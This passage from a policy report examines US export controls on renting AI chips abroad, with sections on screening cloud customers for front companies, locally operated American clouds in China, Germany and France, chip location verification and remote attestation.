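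The threshold is about 750 H100s. Even if a Blackwell chip were no faster than an H100, INF Tech's cluster would be three times the limit and ByteDance's 48 times. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS warns that any that continue without one will face "future export restrictions", so its main threat is again to withhold the next batch of chips.

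BIS also began requiring licences for all advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt, but suppliers must report their shipments. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the reports as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than Aolani, but it would still need a licence to serve ByteDance above the threshold.

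The remote-access requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. ByteDance could presumably use this exception to rent a large cluster for TikTok's recommendations, but the same chips can train a language model at night. An operator that couldn't see inside the tenant's machines would have to infer from their activity which job was running.

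### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would add "remote access" to the activities BIS may control, alongside exports, reexports and transfers, so a rental would no longer have to be described as a transfer. The bill covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then license remote access and penalise companies that provided it without a licence. The Commerce Department would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including their likely economic effects.

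The bill would cover chips that never leave the United States, because its definition of remote access does not depend on where the chip is. If a Chinese company rents 2,000 chips in Virginia, the November rule does not appear to apply, because nobody has exported, reexported or transferred the chips abroad.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). A Republican and a Democrat had introduced a Senate version the month before (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The bill then had to get through the Senate Banking Committee. In late November, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) still described it as having passed only the House.

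The Remote Access Security Act's prospects for 2026 looked poor. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence package, but she did not name the Act among them. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress arrives in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. BIS, which has told Congress that it wanted more powers, would then have to defend the November rule with the powers it already has.

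A smaller bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would probably help most with companies that already want to report. An operator that depends on one Chinese tenant would have little reason to report misuse.

### Screening a shell company

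Since the November rule, suppliers have had to ask foreign data centres who owns their customers, but ownership is only one of the things a careful operator would look at. (Microsoft's agreement with G42 also imposes screening duties, but by private contract.)

Suppose a company registered in Singapore six weeks ago asks to rent 1,600 H100 chips from a Malaysian cloud operator for a year. The company says it makes animated films, but it is a front for a Shanghai AI developer that wants to train a language model. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, the contract is worth about $28 million.

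The operator first checks the customer's legal identity by asking for an extract from the company register, identity documents for the directors, and proof of an address. The shell can supply all of these because it is a real company. Its plan to spend $28 million on computing is a better clue, because the company is a film studio that is six weeks old and has no films or staff.

The operator next looks for the **ultimate owner** by following the shareholdings upwards until it reaches people or a company with a verifiable headquarters. Here it finds a holding company in the British Virgin Islands and, above that, a Singaporean who holds the shares on someone else's behalf. The Shanghai developer controls the shell through a private contract and does not appear in any register. This makes the rental hard to detect but not legal, because the rule covers indirect access and work done "for" a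 Chinese company.

The nationality of the people involved can mislead the operator. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen, but his company counts as Chinese because it is in Shanghai.

The operator may also find that a blacklisted company is a shareholder, as Inspur is in Aivres's parent. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to extend its restrictions on such companies to certain affiliates, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, a blacklisted shareholder is a reason to investigate but might not make the sale unlawful.

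**Payment** is harder to fake than paperwork because someone has to supply the $28 million. The operator should require payment from a bank account in the customer's own name and ask about any payment from a third party. A transfer from a Hong Kong affiliate of the Shanghai developer would expose the scheme. A cautious developer would lend the money to the Singaporean first, so the operator should also ask how a new studio raised it.

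Once the account is open, the operator can record **where users log in from**. But engineers in Shanghai could connect through a rented computer in Singapore, so the operator would see only the Singapore address. Their working hours wouldn't reveal their location either, because Shanghai, Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are in the same time zone. Large uploads and downloads may reveal more, but the shell company can send those through Singapore too.

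The size and pattern of use are better evidence. A film studio can render each frame separately, so its servers exchange little data, and its demand rises and falls with its deadlines. Training a large language model keeps all 1,600 chips busy for weeks while the servers constantly exchange data, and encryption doesn't hide either pattern. The operator will therefore know that the customer lied about the work, though not who the model is for.

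The operator also has to control resale. If its contract lets the shell sublet capacity, dozens of unknown companies may use the same account. A sensible contract forbids subletting without written consent and requires the customer to disclose the names and owners of any subtenants. Katten notes that the rule also covers customers who train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them, so the operator has to check who its customer's clients are.

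The screening fails if nobody acts on a warning. The employee who notices the false film studio needs the power to suspend the account, demand an explanation and keep the logs, even if the sales department objects to losing $28 million. Ignoring a warning is also legally risky, because BIS's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A supplier that cannot get customer information from a data centre may face a presumption that it knew of a forbidden use.

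The three companies involved can see different parts of the deal.

| | Landlord | Cloud operator | Chip seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Usually only the operator's name | The shell's documents | The operator's name, and the shell's if the seller asks in time |
| Money | Rent from the operator | The shell's bank and payer | The operator's payment for the servers |
| Logins | None | The last address in the chain | None |
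| Activity | A steady load of about 3.2 megawatts | Chip usage and traffic between servers | Perhaps repair requests |
| What it can stop | Power and entry to the building | The shell's account | Future servers, spare parts and support |

The chip seller may have delivered the servers a year before the shell existed, in which case it can truthfully report that the operator had no Chinese customers at the time. National Law Review explains that a seller shipping without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change in use could require one. After that, the seller relies on the operator to ask whether a new use needs a licence.

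The Shanghai developer could also set up three shell companies and rent 500 chips through each, which keeps every contract below 750 chips. Because all three work for the same developer, the total is still about twice the threshold, and BIS counts linked data centres together to stop companies from spreading a job over several sites. But the operator has to notice that the three customers are connected. If each uses a different cloud company, there may be no one with enough information to add up the chips.

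### Declarations and inspections

Physical smuggling remains a separate problem from renting. The US government was investigating a Singapore-based company for possible export control violations, according to Eastland. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, identifies the company as Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that American officials reportedly wanted to put on a restricted list. It is unclear from these reports whether officials suspected the company of moving chips to China, giving Chinese customers access to them, or something else.

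The usual paperwork would not show which of these possibilities is true. A buyer signs a declaration that names the end user and the place where the servers will stay. The seller can check that the company exists and the address is real, but a smuggler with a registered company and a rented warehouse passes both checks. The declaration is more useful after the chips disappear, when investigators can compare it with shipping records and ask who signed it.

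Site inspections are better if the inspectors do more than count racks. Suppose a data centre has 500 racks, as ByteDance's planned cluster does, and someone has removed all 1,800 chips from 25 of them. If an inspector opens 20 racks at random, the chance of finding at least one empty rack is about 65 per cent. If the data centre's staff choose which racks to open, the chance may be close to zero. The inspector can improve the odds by checking serial numbers against the seller's records and by arriving unannounced, though in Malaysia an American official would need the government's cooperation for an unannounced visit.

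Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Comparing the two figures could expose a large theft, because 1,800 missing chips would reduce a site's power demand by several megawatts. But the comparison would not show who was renting the chips, since they use the same amount of electricity whoever the tenant is. A physical inspection has the same limit. An inspector who found every server in place at Aolani could not have told from that whether ByteDance needed a licence.

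### Whether to allow supervised rental

In *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), FDD Action, which lobbies on American security policy, calls the gap between buying and renting chips dangerous because foreign adversaries can remotely use chips they are not allowed to own. Export controls on AI chips are meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, and a chip in Malaysia provides as much computing power as one in Shanghai. BIS says developers could use that power to build models that help with weapons, espionage or cyberattacks. Since an operator can rarely tell a military use from a commercial one, supporters of a ban can reasonably argue that supervision won't catch the cases that matter most.

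But a rented chip has some advantages for Washington over one that a Chinese company owns. The operator can cut off the tenant, and the chip stays in a country that wants more American hardware. The operator can also learn more from a Chinese customer that rents openly than from a shell company. ByteDance was named in the Wall Street Journal partly because it had no strong reason to hide. If BIS banned every such rental, some Chinese developers would give up, but others would pay for better front companies.

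Opponents of tighter chip controls also worry about pushing customers towards Chinese suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, says that strict American export rules on satellites after 1998 encouraged foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. It adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The piece is about other restrictions, but the argument could apply to rental as well. The Huawei figures are weak support for it, though, because Chinese companies bought more Huawei chips even while they could still rent American ones in Malaysia.

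The November rule allows a compromise. BIS will review licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so it could let a named Chinese company rent a fixed number of chips for a stated purpose. It could also require the operator to ban resale, send usage records to American officials and suspend the account if the work changed. Such a licence would be reasonable for a hospital company that wanted to run a finished model, but much harder to justify for training, because the tenant would keep the trained model after the licence ended.

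The choice of operator matters as much as these conditions. A large cloud company can afford to suspend one Chinese customer before explaining why. Aolani would risk most of its business by doing so, and possibly its ability to pay for $2.5 billion of servers.

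## American clouds run by local companies in China, Germany and France

In the Gulf, American officials have usually wanted an American company to hold the administrator accounts, but some other governments want American cloud software to run on machines that only local staff can administer. Foreign cloud companies have worked this way in China for about a decade, and France now expects it for much of its sensitive public data. In Germany, Microsoft ran a service until 2021 in which a German company decided who could see customers' data.

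### Azure and Amazon in China

Cloud providers in China need telecoms permits, and only locally registered companies with less than 50 per cent foreign investment can apply for them, according to Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*, a guide for business customers. Microsoft therefore licenses its technology to 21Vianet, a Chinese data centre company whose subsidiary, Shanghai Blue Cloud, runs Azure in China. Beijing Sinnet Technology runs the Amazon Web Services (AWS) region in Beijing, and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) runs another in Ningxia, in the north-west. AWS says its role is to supply technology, guidance and expertise.

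The Chinese services have their own accounts. A login for Amazon's global cloud doesn't work in the Chinese regions, and vice versa, and a company needs a Chinese business licence to register, according to AWS China's *Amazon Web Services FAQs*. Azure in China is also a physically separate system. An administrator with full powers over the global cloud therefore has no powers over the Chinese one unless the Chinese operator grants them.

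Customers sign their contracts with the Chinese operator. In its customer agreement, Sinnet (2025) states that it, not Amazon, runs the service, and that customers get no contractual rights against Amazon. Chinese law governs the agreement, and disputes go to arbitration in Beijing.

Sinnet has most of the powers a careful operator would want against a front company. It can demand identity documents, forbid resale, and suspend an account immediately on notice if its use looks abnormal or possibly fraudulent. But Sinnet must use these powers as Chinese law requires. It promises not to look at or disclose customers' content except for maintenance, or where necessary to comply with Chinese law or a "request" from the authorities. Each party must also comply with all "applicable" export control laws, but the agreement does not specify which country's. Three arbitrators in Beijing would decide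 any dispute between Sinnet and a customer over whether an American rule applied.

In 2017 AWS agreed to sell the Beijing region's hardware to the Chinese company Sinnet for more than $300 million, according to Capacity Media's *AWS arrives in Ningxia to set up second cloud partnership in China*, which linked the sale to new Chinese rules on foreign firms. After the sale, Sinnet owned the hardware and held administrative control over it.

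It is harder to establish how the American companies get access for repairs. The playbook claims that Microsoft has no access to data that customers keep with 21Vianet. It also says that customers with premium support can get a call from a senior engineer at the "technology licensor", which is Microsoft. Both can be true, because an engineer can give advice over the phone without logging in. However, Microsoft says on a security page of the Chinese Azure site that its support staff get temporary access to customer data when a case requires it, under policies that Microsoft itself audits. The page does not mention 21Vianet, so someone may have copied it from the documentation for the global service. If the page is accurate, the claim of no access is wrong. 21Vianet's own procedure for supervising Microsoft's engineers does not appear to be public.

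Amazon may know something about who the customers are. Sinnet's privacy policy (2024) allows it to share personal information with Amazon's companies for technical and customer support. This covers account details and support tickets, but not the content that customers store. Amazon would probably learn most about customers who ask for support, which a front company has good reason to avoid doing.

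Sinnet and 21Vianet both have their headquarters in China, so neither can lawfully import advanced AI chips without a BIS licence. In its playbook, Microsoft advertises Cognitive Services, a set of ready-made tools for tasks such as recognising speech and images. These tools do not need a huge cluster. To offer the best closed American models, Microsoft would have to put the models' weights on machines that Chinese administrators control.

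### The German data trustee

Microsoft announced its German cloud in 2015. It would offer Azure and Microsoft's office software from data centres in Magdeburg and Frankfurt, with T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, as "data trustee". Microsoft would provide operational and technical support, while Deutsche Telekom would control access to customer data and supervise access to the infrastructure that held it. Customers signed a contract with Microsoft and an amendment that appointed T-Systems.

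A repair illustrates the trustee's powers. Suppose a virtual machine belonging to an insurer in Hamburg won't start, and the insurer opens a support request with Microsoft.

A Microsoft engineer would presumably first try to diagnose the fault from information that contains no customer data. If that failed, the engineer had to ask T-Systems for access. Microsoft could not grant itself access, according to ITPro Today's *Microsoft opens up Azure cloud in Germany even it can't access easily*.

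T-Systems could then approve access to one area for a limited time. Microsoft's example of an area is a group of two virtual machines, some storage, a network and an external address. An engineer with administrator rights over that group could repair the insurer's machine but couldn't open its other servers or its mailboxes.

During the repair, someone from T-Systems escorted the session and watched the engineer work. The system revoked access automatically when the time ran out, and it logged the process where Microsoft couldn't reach it. The insurer could then check that its machine worked and close the request.

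This arrangement is a good version of two-person approval, because the engineer and the approver worked for different companies. But it depended on the watcher understanding what was on the screen, and a command that copies a disk to repair it can look much like one that copies it to steal the data. T-Systems also watched people, while Microsoft wrote the software that enforced the permissions.

In August 2018 Microsoft announced that it would stop accepting new customers for the German cloud and would open ordinary Azure regions in Germany instead. It said that customers' needs had changed and that the cloud's isolation limited the flexibility and consistency they wanted. Customers had also paid more for the German cloud and waited longer for new features. The service closed in October 2021, and its customers had to move.

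### Possession, custody or control

Microsoft's dispute with American prosecutors over emails stored in Dublin helps explain why it wanted a trustee. The prosecutors obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013, and Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant did not apply to data stored abroad. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act. The act requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data covered by a valid order if the data is in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

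Storing data in Paris does not guarantee protection from the American authorities if Microsoft runs the machines. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to those authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened.

A company can protect the data better by making sure its American supplier cannot obtain it. Some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to the data, while others ask whether it has the practical ability to get it. In the German cloud, Microsoft had neither unless T-Systems approved a session. But a prosecutor could have argued that being able to change the software gave Microsoft the practical ability to read the data, although ordering such a change would have been a drastic step.

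Microsoft stopped taking new German customers five months after Congress passed the act, but probably for commercial reasons rather than because the act had made the trustee useless. The act depends on control of the data, which the trustee had taken away from Microsoft.

The act can apply even to a foreign provider with no American shareholders, if it does enough business in the United States for American courts to have jurisdiction over it. A French operator with no American customers or offices is therefore much less likely to be subject to it than one with a large business in the United States.

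### S3NS, Bleu and the French rules

France has gone further than Germany and replaced the American operator altogether. ANSSI, the French government's cyber security agency, issues a security qualification for cloud services called SecNumCloud. Public bodies and operators of essential services are among those that must use a qualified provider, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Thales, a French defence and technology company, sells a qualified service, so it has an interest in describing the requirement broadly.

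That service comes from S3NS, a joint venture that Thales and Google created in 2022. Google provides the software, and S3NS runs the cloud and its data centres with nearly 200 employees in France. Its main product, PREMI3NS, received the qualification on 17 December 2025. It covered more than twenty services, from basic computing and storage to platforms for building applications. In *S3NS & Sovereignty*, Patience (2026) counts 276 requirements for the qualification, in 15 areas of security.

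The ownership requirements allow a single company from outside the European Union to hold no more than 24 per cent of the capital or voting rights, and all such companies together no more than 39 per cent, according to Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress*. Google could therefore never outvote Thales. The French government wants the American partner to have little control, whereas in Saudi Arabia, AMD and Cisco may have ended up with little control over their venture with Humain because of how they negotiated it.

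The ownership limits would achieve little if Google's engineers could still log in. ANSSI therefore also examines who the administrators are, where they work, and how the provider uses subcontractors. Administrators need dedicated workstations that are isolated from other systems. Only S3NS employees run PREMI3NS, according to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*. Qualification is followed by an audit every year and a full review every three years. These checks are much closer to the Diffusion Rule's yearly outside assessment than anything G42 or Humain has published, although they address a different threat.

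Bleu, which is owned by Orange and Capgemini with no Microsoft stake, has a similar plan for Azure and Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software. Bleu was still going through the qualification process when S3NS completed it in December 2025, so a ministry should check ANSSI's published list of qualified services before relying on Bleu.

### Checking Google's updates

S3NS still depends on Google for new software. If it installed every update automatically, Google could in principle change anything in the cloud without needing an account there. So S3NS intercepts each update and sends it to a separate "quarantine" environment, which contains no customer data.

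S3NS uses automated tools to take each update's program files apart and test them against a series of security criteria. It then runs the new version and compares its behaviour with that of the old one before deciding whether to install the update for customers. S3NS also has access to Google's source code, the form in which programmers write software, but it still needs to inspect the finished files because a supplier could show one version of the code and deliver another.

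S3NS updates about five million components a year, or nearly 14,000 a day. To check them all, each of its 200 employees would have to review almost 70 a day, every day of the year. People can't read most of the changes, so the protection depends heavily on the automated tests. These should catch a clumsy change, such as a program that starts sending data to an unfamiliar address. They are less likely to catch a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, or code that stays inactive until a certain date.

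Delaying updates gives attackers time to exploit known flaws. Suppose Google fixes a serious flaw and S3NS takes ten days to test the fix. During those days, attackers can study the fix and use the flaw against S3NS, even though Google's other customers are already protected. S3NS could shorten the tests for urgent fixes, but then a supplier that wanted to sneak in a harmful change would have a reason to mark it as urgent.

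Thales's process still improves on the German arrangement as Microsoft described it, because S3NS checks software as well as people. No outsider has published a test of how well the process works. Thales has moved its own computing and sensitive engineering work to S3NS, which suggests confidence, though it also wants other customers to follow.

### AI chips and models in France

S3NS qualified its general cloud services before it had much AI to sell. Thales said in its announcement that the qualification would help it add managed AI services, but it named no AI chips. In March 2026 Patience found that S3NS planned to add the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, over the following 18 months. A customer that rents suitable machines can install an openly published model without waiting for Google.

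If S3NS offered Google's closed Gemini models, Google would have to put the weights on machines that S3NS's administrators control, where S3NS's staff might be able to copy them. The French rules don't address this problem. Google would be in the same position as the ministry at the imaginary 100-megawatt site, with its model on someone else's servers. It could ask for isolated memory, supervised sessions and a copy of the logs, but S3NS would have to provide the logs without revealing what its customers were doing. The same problem would arise if Bleu ran OpenAI's models.

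The risk is smaller in France than it would be in China, because France is an ally and Thales already handles military secrets. An American developer might still reasonably offer S3NS an older model first.

### Who watches for Chinese customers

The arrangement that keeps Google from reading a French ministry's files also makes it hard for Google to notice customers that American law forbids it to serve. Google Cloud tells customers of its partner-operated clouds that the partner handles billing separately and that their usage doesn't appear in Google's console. If a Shanghai developer rented 2,000 AI chips through a front company in Lyon, Google wouldn't see the account, the bill or any unusual activity.

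Core42's software in the UAE creates a milder version of this conflict, because it hides customers' data from Microsoft, which still runs the control plane. In France, Google gives up the control plane as well. S3NS would break the French rules if it accepted an American operator, which Lutnick promised for the Emirati data centres.

The United States doesn't generally require a licence for AI chips going to France, so it has not had to insist on an American operator there. But the November 2026 remote-access rule applies in every country. If a front company in Lyon used more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, someone would need a licence, and only S3NS could know that the limit had been passed.

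S3NS has two teams that monitor its systems for signs of an attack, one of its own and one at Thales. The teams would notice a front company only if S3NS also asked them to look for customers whose activity didn't match what they had declared.

Google, as the supplier, could ask S3NS how it screens customers and whether Chinese companies own any of the large ones. S3NS could answer without letting Google see any customer's files. But Google would be relying on S3NS's word, and some French customers would object to S3NS giving even their names to an American company.

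An independent auditor could reduce both problems by inspecting the customer list and usage records in France and telling the supplier only whether any customer needed a licence. Auditors already visit S3NS every year for ANSSI, so the extra work might not be large. The auditor would miss a customer whose owner was well hidden, for the same reasons that screening fails in Malaysia, but an American operator would also have this problem.

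This sort of monitoring would be pointless in China. Companies need a Chinese business licence to open an account with Sinnet or NWCD, so nearly every business customer is one that the American rules are meant to restrict, and Amazon wouldn't learn much from a list of them. BIS has to decide whether to let Chinese companies use the chips before they are exported.

### What an American withdrawal would do

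Even after handing over the administrator accounts, the American suppliers have something to withhold. Most of it would hurt slowly.

| What the American side withholds | On the first day | After a year or more |
|---|---|---|
| The licence to use the software | The machines keep running, unless the software has to check in with its maker | The operator stops, settles or runs the software unlawfully |
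| Updates | Customers notice nothing | Known flaws accumulate, and the operator has to fix or isolate them itself |
| Help from engineers | Routine repairs continue | Rare faults take much longer to solve |
| Spare parts | The operator uses its stock | Capacity shrinks as parts fail |
| New chips | Existing chips keep working | Customers with demanding AI work go elsewhere |

The first row depends on how thoroughly the operator has separated its cloud from the supplier's. Victor Vuillard, technical director of S3NS, says Google helped the company break "all possible dependencies" on the rest of Google's systems. If he is right, Google could not stop PREMI3NS from California. But if S3NS missed a dependency, such as a program that must contact a Google server before it starts, part of the service could fail the next time the machines restarted.

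The supply of parts would run down gradually. A French-run cluster of 10,000 AI chips that lost 5 per cent of its working chips each year and couldn't replace them would still have about 8,600 after three years. By then the chips would be near the end of their useful life, so the lack of new ones would probably matter more than the failures.

Updates are the more urgent problem for an ordinary cloud. Without Google's updates, S3NS could write some fixes itself because it can read the source code, but a company of 200 people can't replace Google's engineers for long. It would probably have to freeze the software, switch off the riskiest features and help its customers leave. A hospital would have months to move its records, whereas an American operator could close its account in minutes.

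Chinese customers may have less time because of Sinnet's contract. Sinnet normally gives 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function, but not if it has lost the right to use someone else's intellectual property. It can also end a customer's agreement immediately if its relationship with a technology supplier ends. Customers usually have 30 days after termination to retrieve their data, but Sinnet doesn't promise this in such a case. Customers could therefore lose the right to use machines that might still be able to run for another year. But the Chinese government would probably press Sinnet to keep the service running, and Amazon couldn't log in to shut it down.

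## Checking from a distance where chips are and what they run

Google has no administrator accounts at S3NS, and Nvidia has none at Humain. But modern AI chips leave the factory with a secret key inside, which lets a computer on another continent identify them. Engineers use that key to work out the farthest a chip could be from that computer and, through remote attestation, to confirm what software the chip started with. By early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some form of check on exported chips, and Nvidia had told many of its foreign customers to install its monitoring software.

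### Measuring distance by response time

A location check needs a trusted server in a known place, such as a locked room in Abu Dhabi. The server sends the chip a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. A valid signature shows that the answer came from that chip's key, and because the number is new, nobody could have prepared the answer earlier. The server also times the exchange.

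Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A round trip of 4 milliseconds covers at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the sender. Beijing is about 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a chip moved to Beijing would need at least 60 milliseconds to answer a signal from Abu Dhabi. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light in fibre, and a very cautious inspector might allow for a thief relaying the signals through a chain of radio towers. The 4-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 600 kilometres, and a reply from Beijing would take at least 40 milliseconds, so the inspector could still easily tell the two cities apart.

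Real answers take longer than the minimum, because cables bend, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. A thief can add delay but can't remove any, so a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby. With such an answer, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A slow answer could mean a stolen chip or just a busy network. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

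IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from a Washington think tank, estimated that a software version of the method would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A small team of engineers later built a prototype for Nvidia's H100 in a few weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly already uses something similar to protect its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

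Response times give little information about where a chip is within a region. A circle with a 400-kilometre radius around Abu Dhabi includes Dubai, Doha and part of the Iranian coast. More servers in different places would shrink the area, but they could not distinguish Core42's building from one across the street belonging to an unlisted company, which would need a licence to have the chip.

Delay checks also require the chip to be switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. In April 2026 the Malaysian landlord of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for suspected smuggling, ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another tenant. Any company in that position has to unplug its servers and move them, perhaps for legitimate reasons, and delay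 checks could be impossible for weeks. IAPS suggests using delay checks first and sending an inspector when something looks wrong.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip, and neither would an inspector's count of the racks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one", but a count does not identify Megaspeed's customers.

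### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia presented its product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres, and made it generally available for free in May 2026. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power and utilisation to Nvidia's cloud service, where the operator can see them on a dashboard. The agent can't change anything on the server.

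In November 2026 Nvidia began to require cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the tool if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It hasn't announced when they must comply, which generations of chips they must enrol or what happens to companies that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Nvidia could presumably stop selling to companies that refuse.

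Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at that point, about as many as the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should hold.

It is unclear how the tool establishes a location. In December 2025 an Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. But two instruction documents published by Nvidia describe a much simpler method and do not mention timing. In the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the customer sorts machines into "compute zones", such as data centres or countries. In a later version, described on Nvidia's *Inventory* page, the agent on the customer's own server supplies the zone.

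If the zone were the only evidence, a dishonest operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Malaysia". Nvidia may also time the agent's messages, though its instructions don't describe this. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will verify locations during audits, which an inspector would need to know before relying on the result.

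The records belong mainly to the operator. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits, and Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. So BIS would again rely on what a company reports about itself, though signed evidence from the chips would make part of that report hard to fake.

That signed evidence is not available for every chip. Nvidia says on its developer blog that the service monitors its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers attestation only for the last two. That excludes Microsoft's first licensed chips in the UAE, which were a mix of H100s and H200s, both Hopper chips, and older A100s. Attestation would cover Humain's GB300s but not its AMD cluster.

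Core42 and Humain rent out Nvidia chips, so they appear to be foreign neoclouds, though Nvidia has not named them. Microsoft and Oracle are American, so the new requirement doesn't apply to their data halls in Abu Dhabi.

### The Chip Security Act

A law could cover every chip maker. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over chips diverted to China, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

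The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. Still, the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own statements about its software make it hard to believe the industry's claim that location checks are infeasible.

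On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Eastland reported that this was the last approval the bill needed from the congressional leaders negotiating the package. Congress has passed the package every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law.

The Chip Security Act is much more flexible than its reputation as a tracking law suggests. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of enactment. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, in which "periodic on-site audits or inventories" can count as such a mechanism. Timed signals and company declarations are also options. According to ZDNet Korea, the department could also accept companies' existing security practices, and waive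 some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

The Commerce Department's choice will therefore matter more than the vote. If the department accepts declarations, an operator could comply by signing a form much like the ones smugglers already sign, whereas timed signals would be hard to fake from thousands of kilometres away. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that signals were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

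Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. This is a reasonable complaint, because an operator that knows the date can borrow servers to fill its empty racks. But the department could still demand surprise visits under the quoted definition.

The requirement applies when somebody exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it might not cover the tens of thousands of chips already running in the Gulf. It also refers to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, which would give companies an argument against adopting better ones invented later.

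The bill does not deal with rented chips. Another bill in the same package, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions meant to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

### From the chip's key to the model's key

Remote attestation is most useful when combined with confidential computing, the isolated memory that hides data from administrators on Core42's platform. A model's owner can then refuse to decrypt the weights outside that memory.

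Suppose the ministry at the imaginary 100-megawatt site wants to run its one-terabyte model on the operator's machines without letting the operator copy it.

1. At the factory, the chip maker puts a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anybody can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but only the secret key can make them.
2. When the server starts, the AI chip calculates short codes from its firmware and settings. These codes, called measurements, change if anyone alters the firmware. The server's main processor does the same for the software in its isolated memory.
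3. The ministry's key server sends a fresh random number. Each processor signs the number together with its measurements.
4. A verification service checks the certificates and signatures, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. Nvidia runs such a service for its own chips, which returns a pass or a fail.
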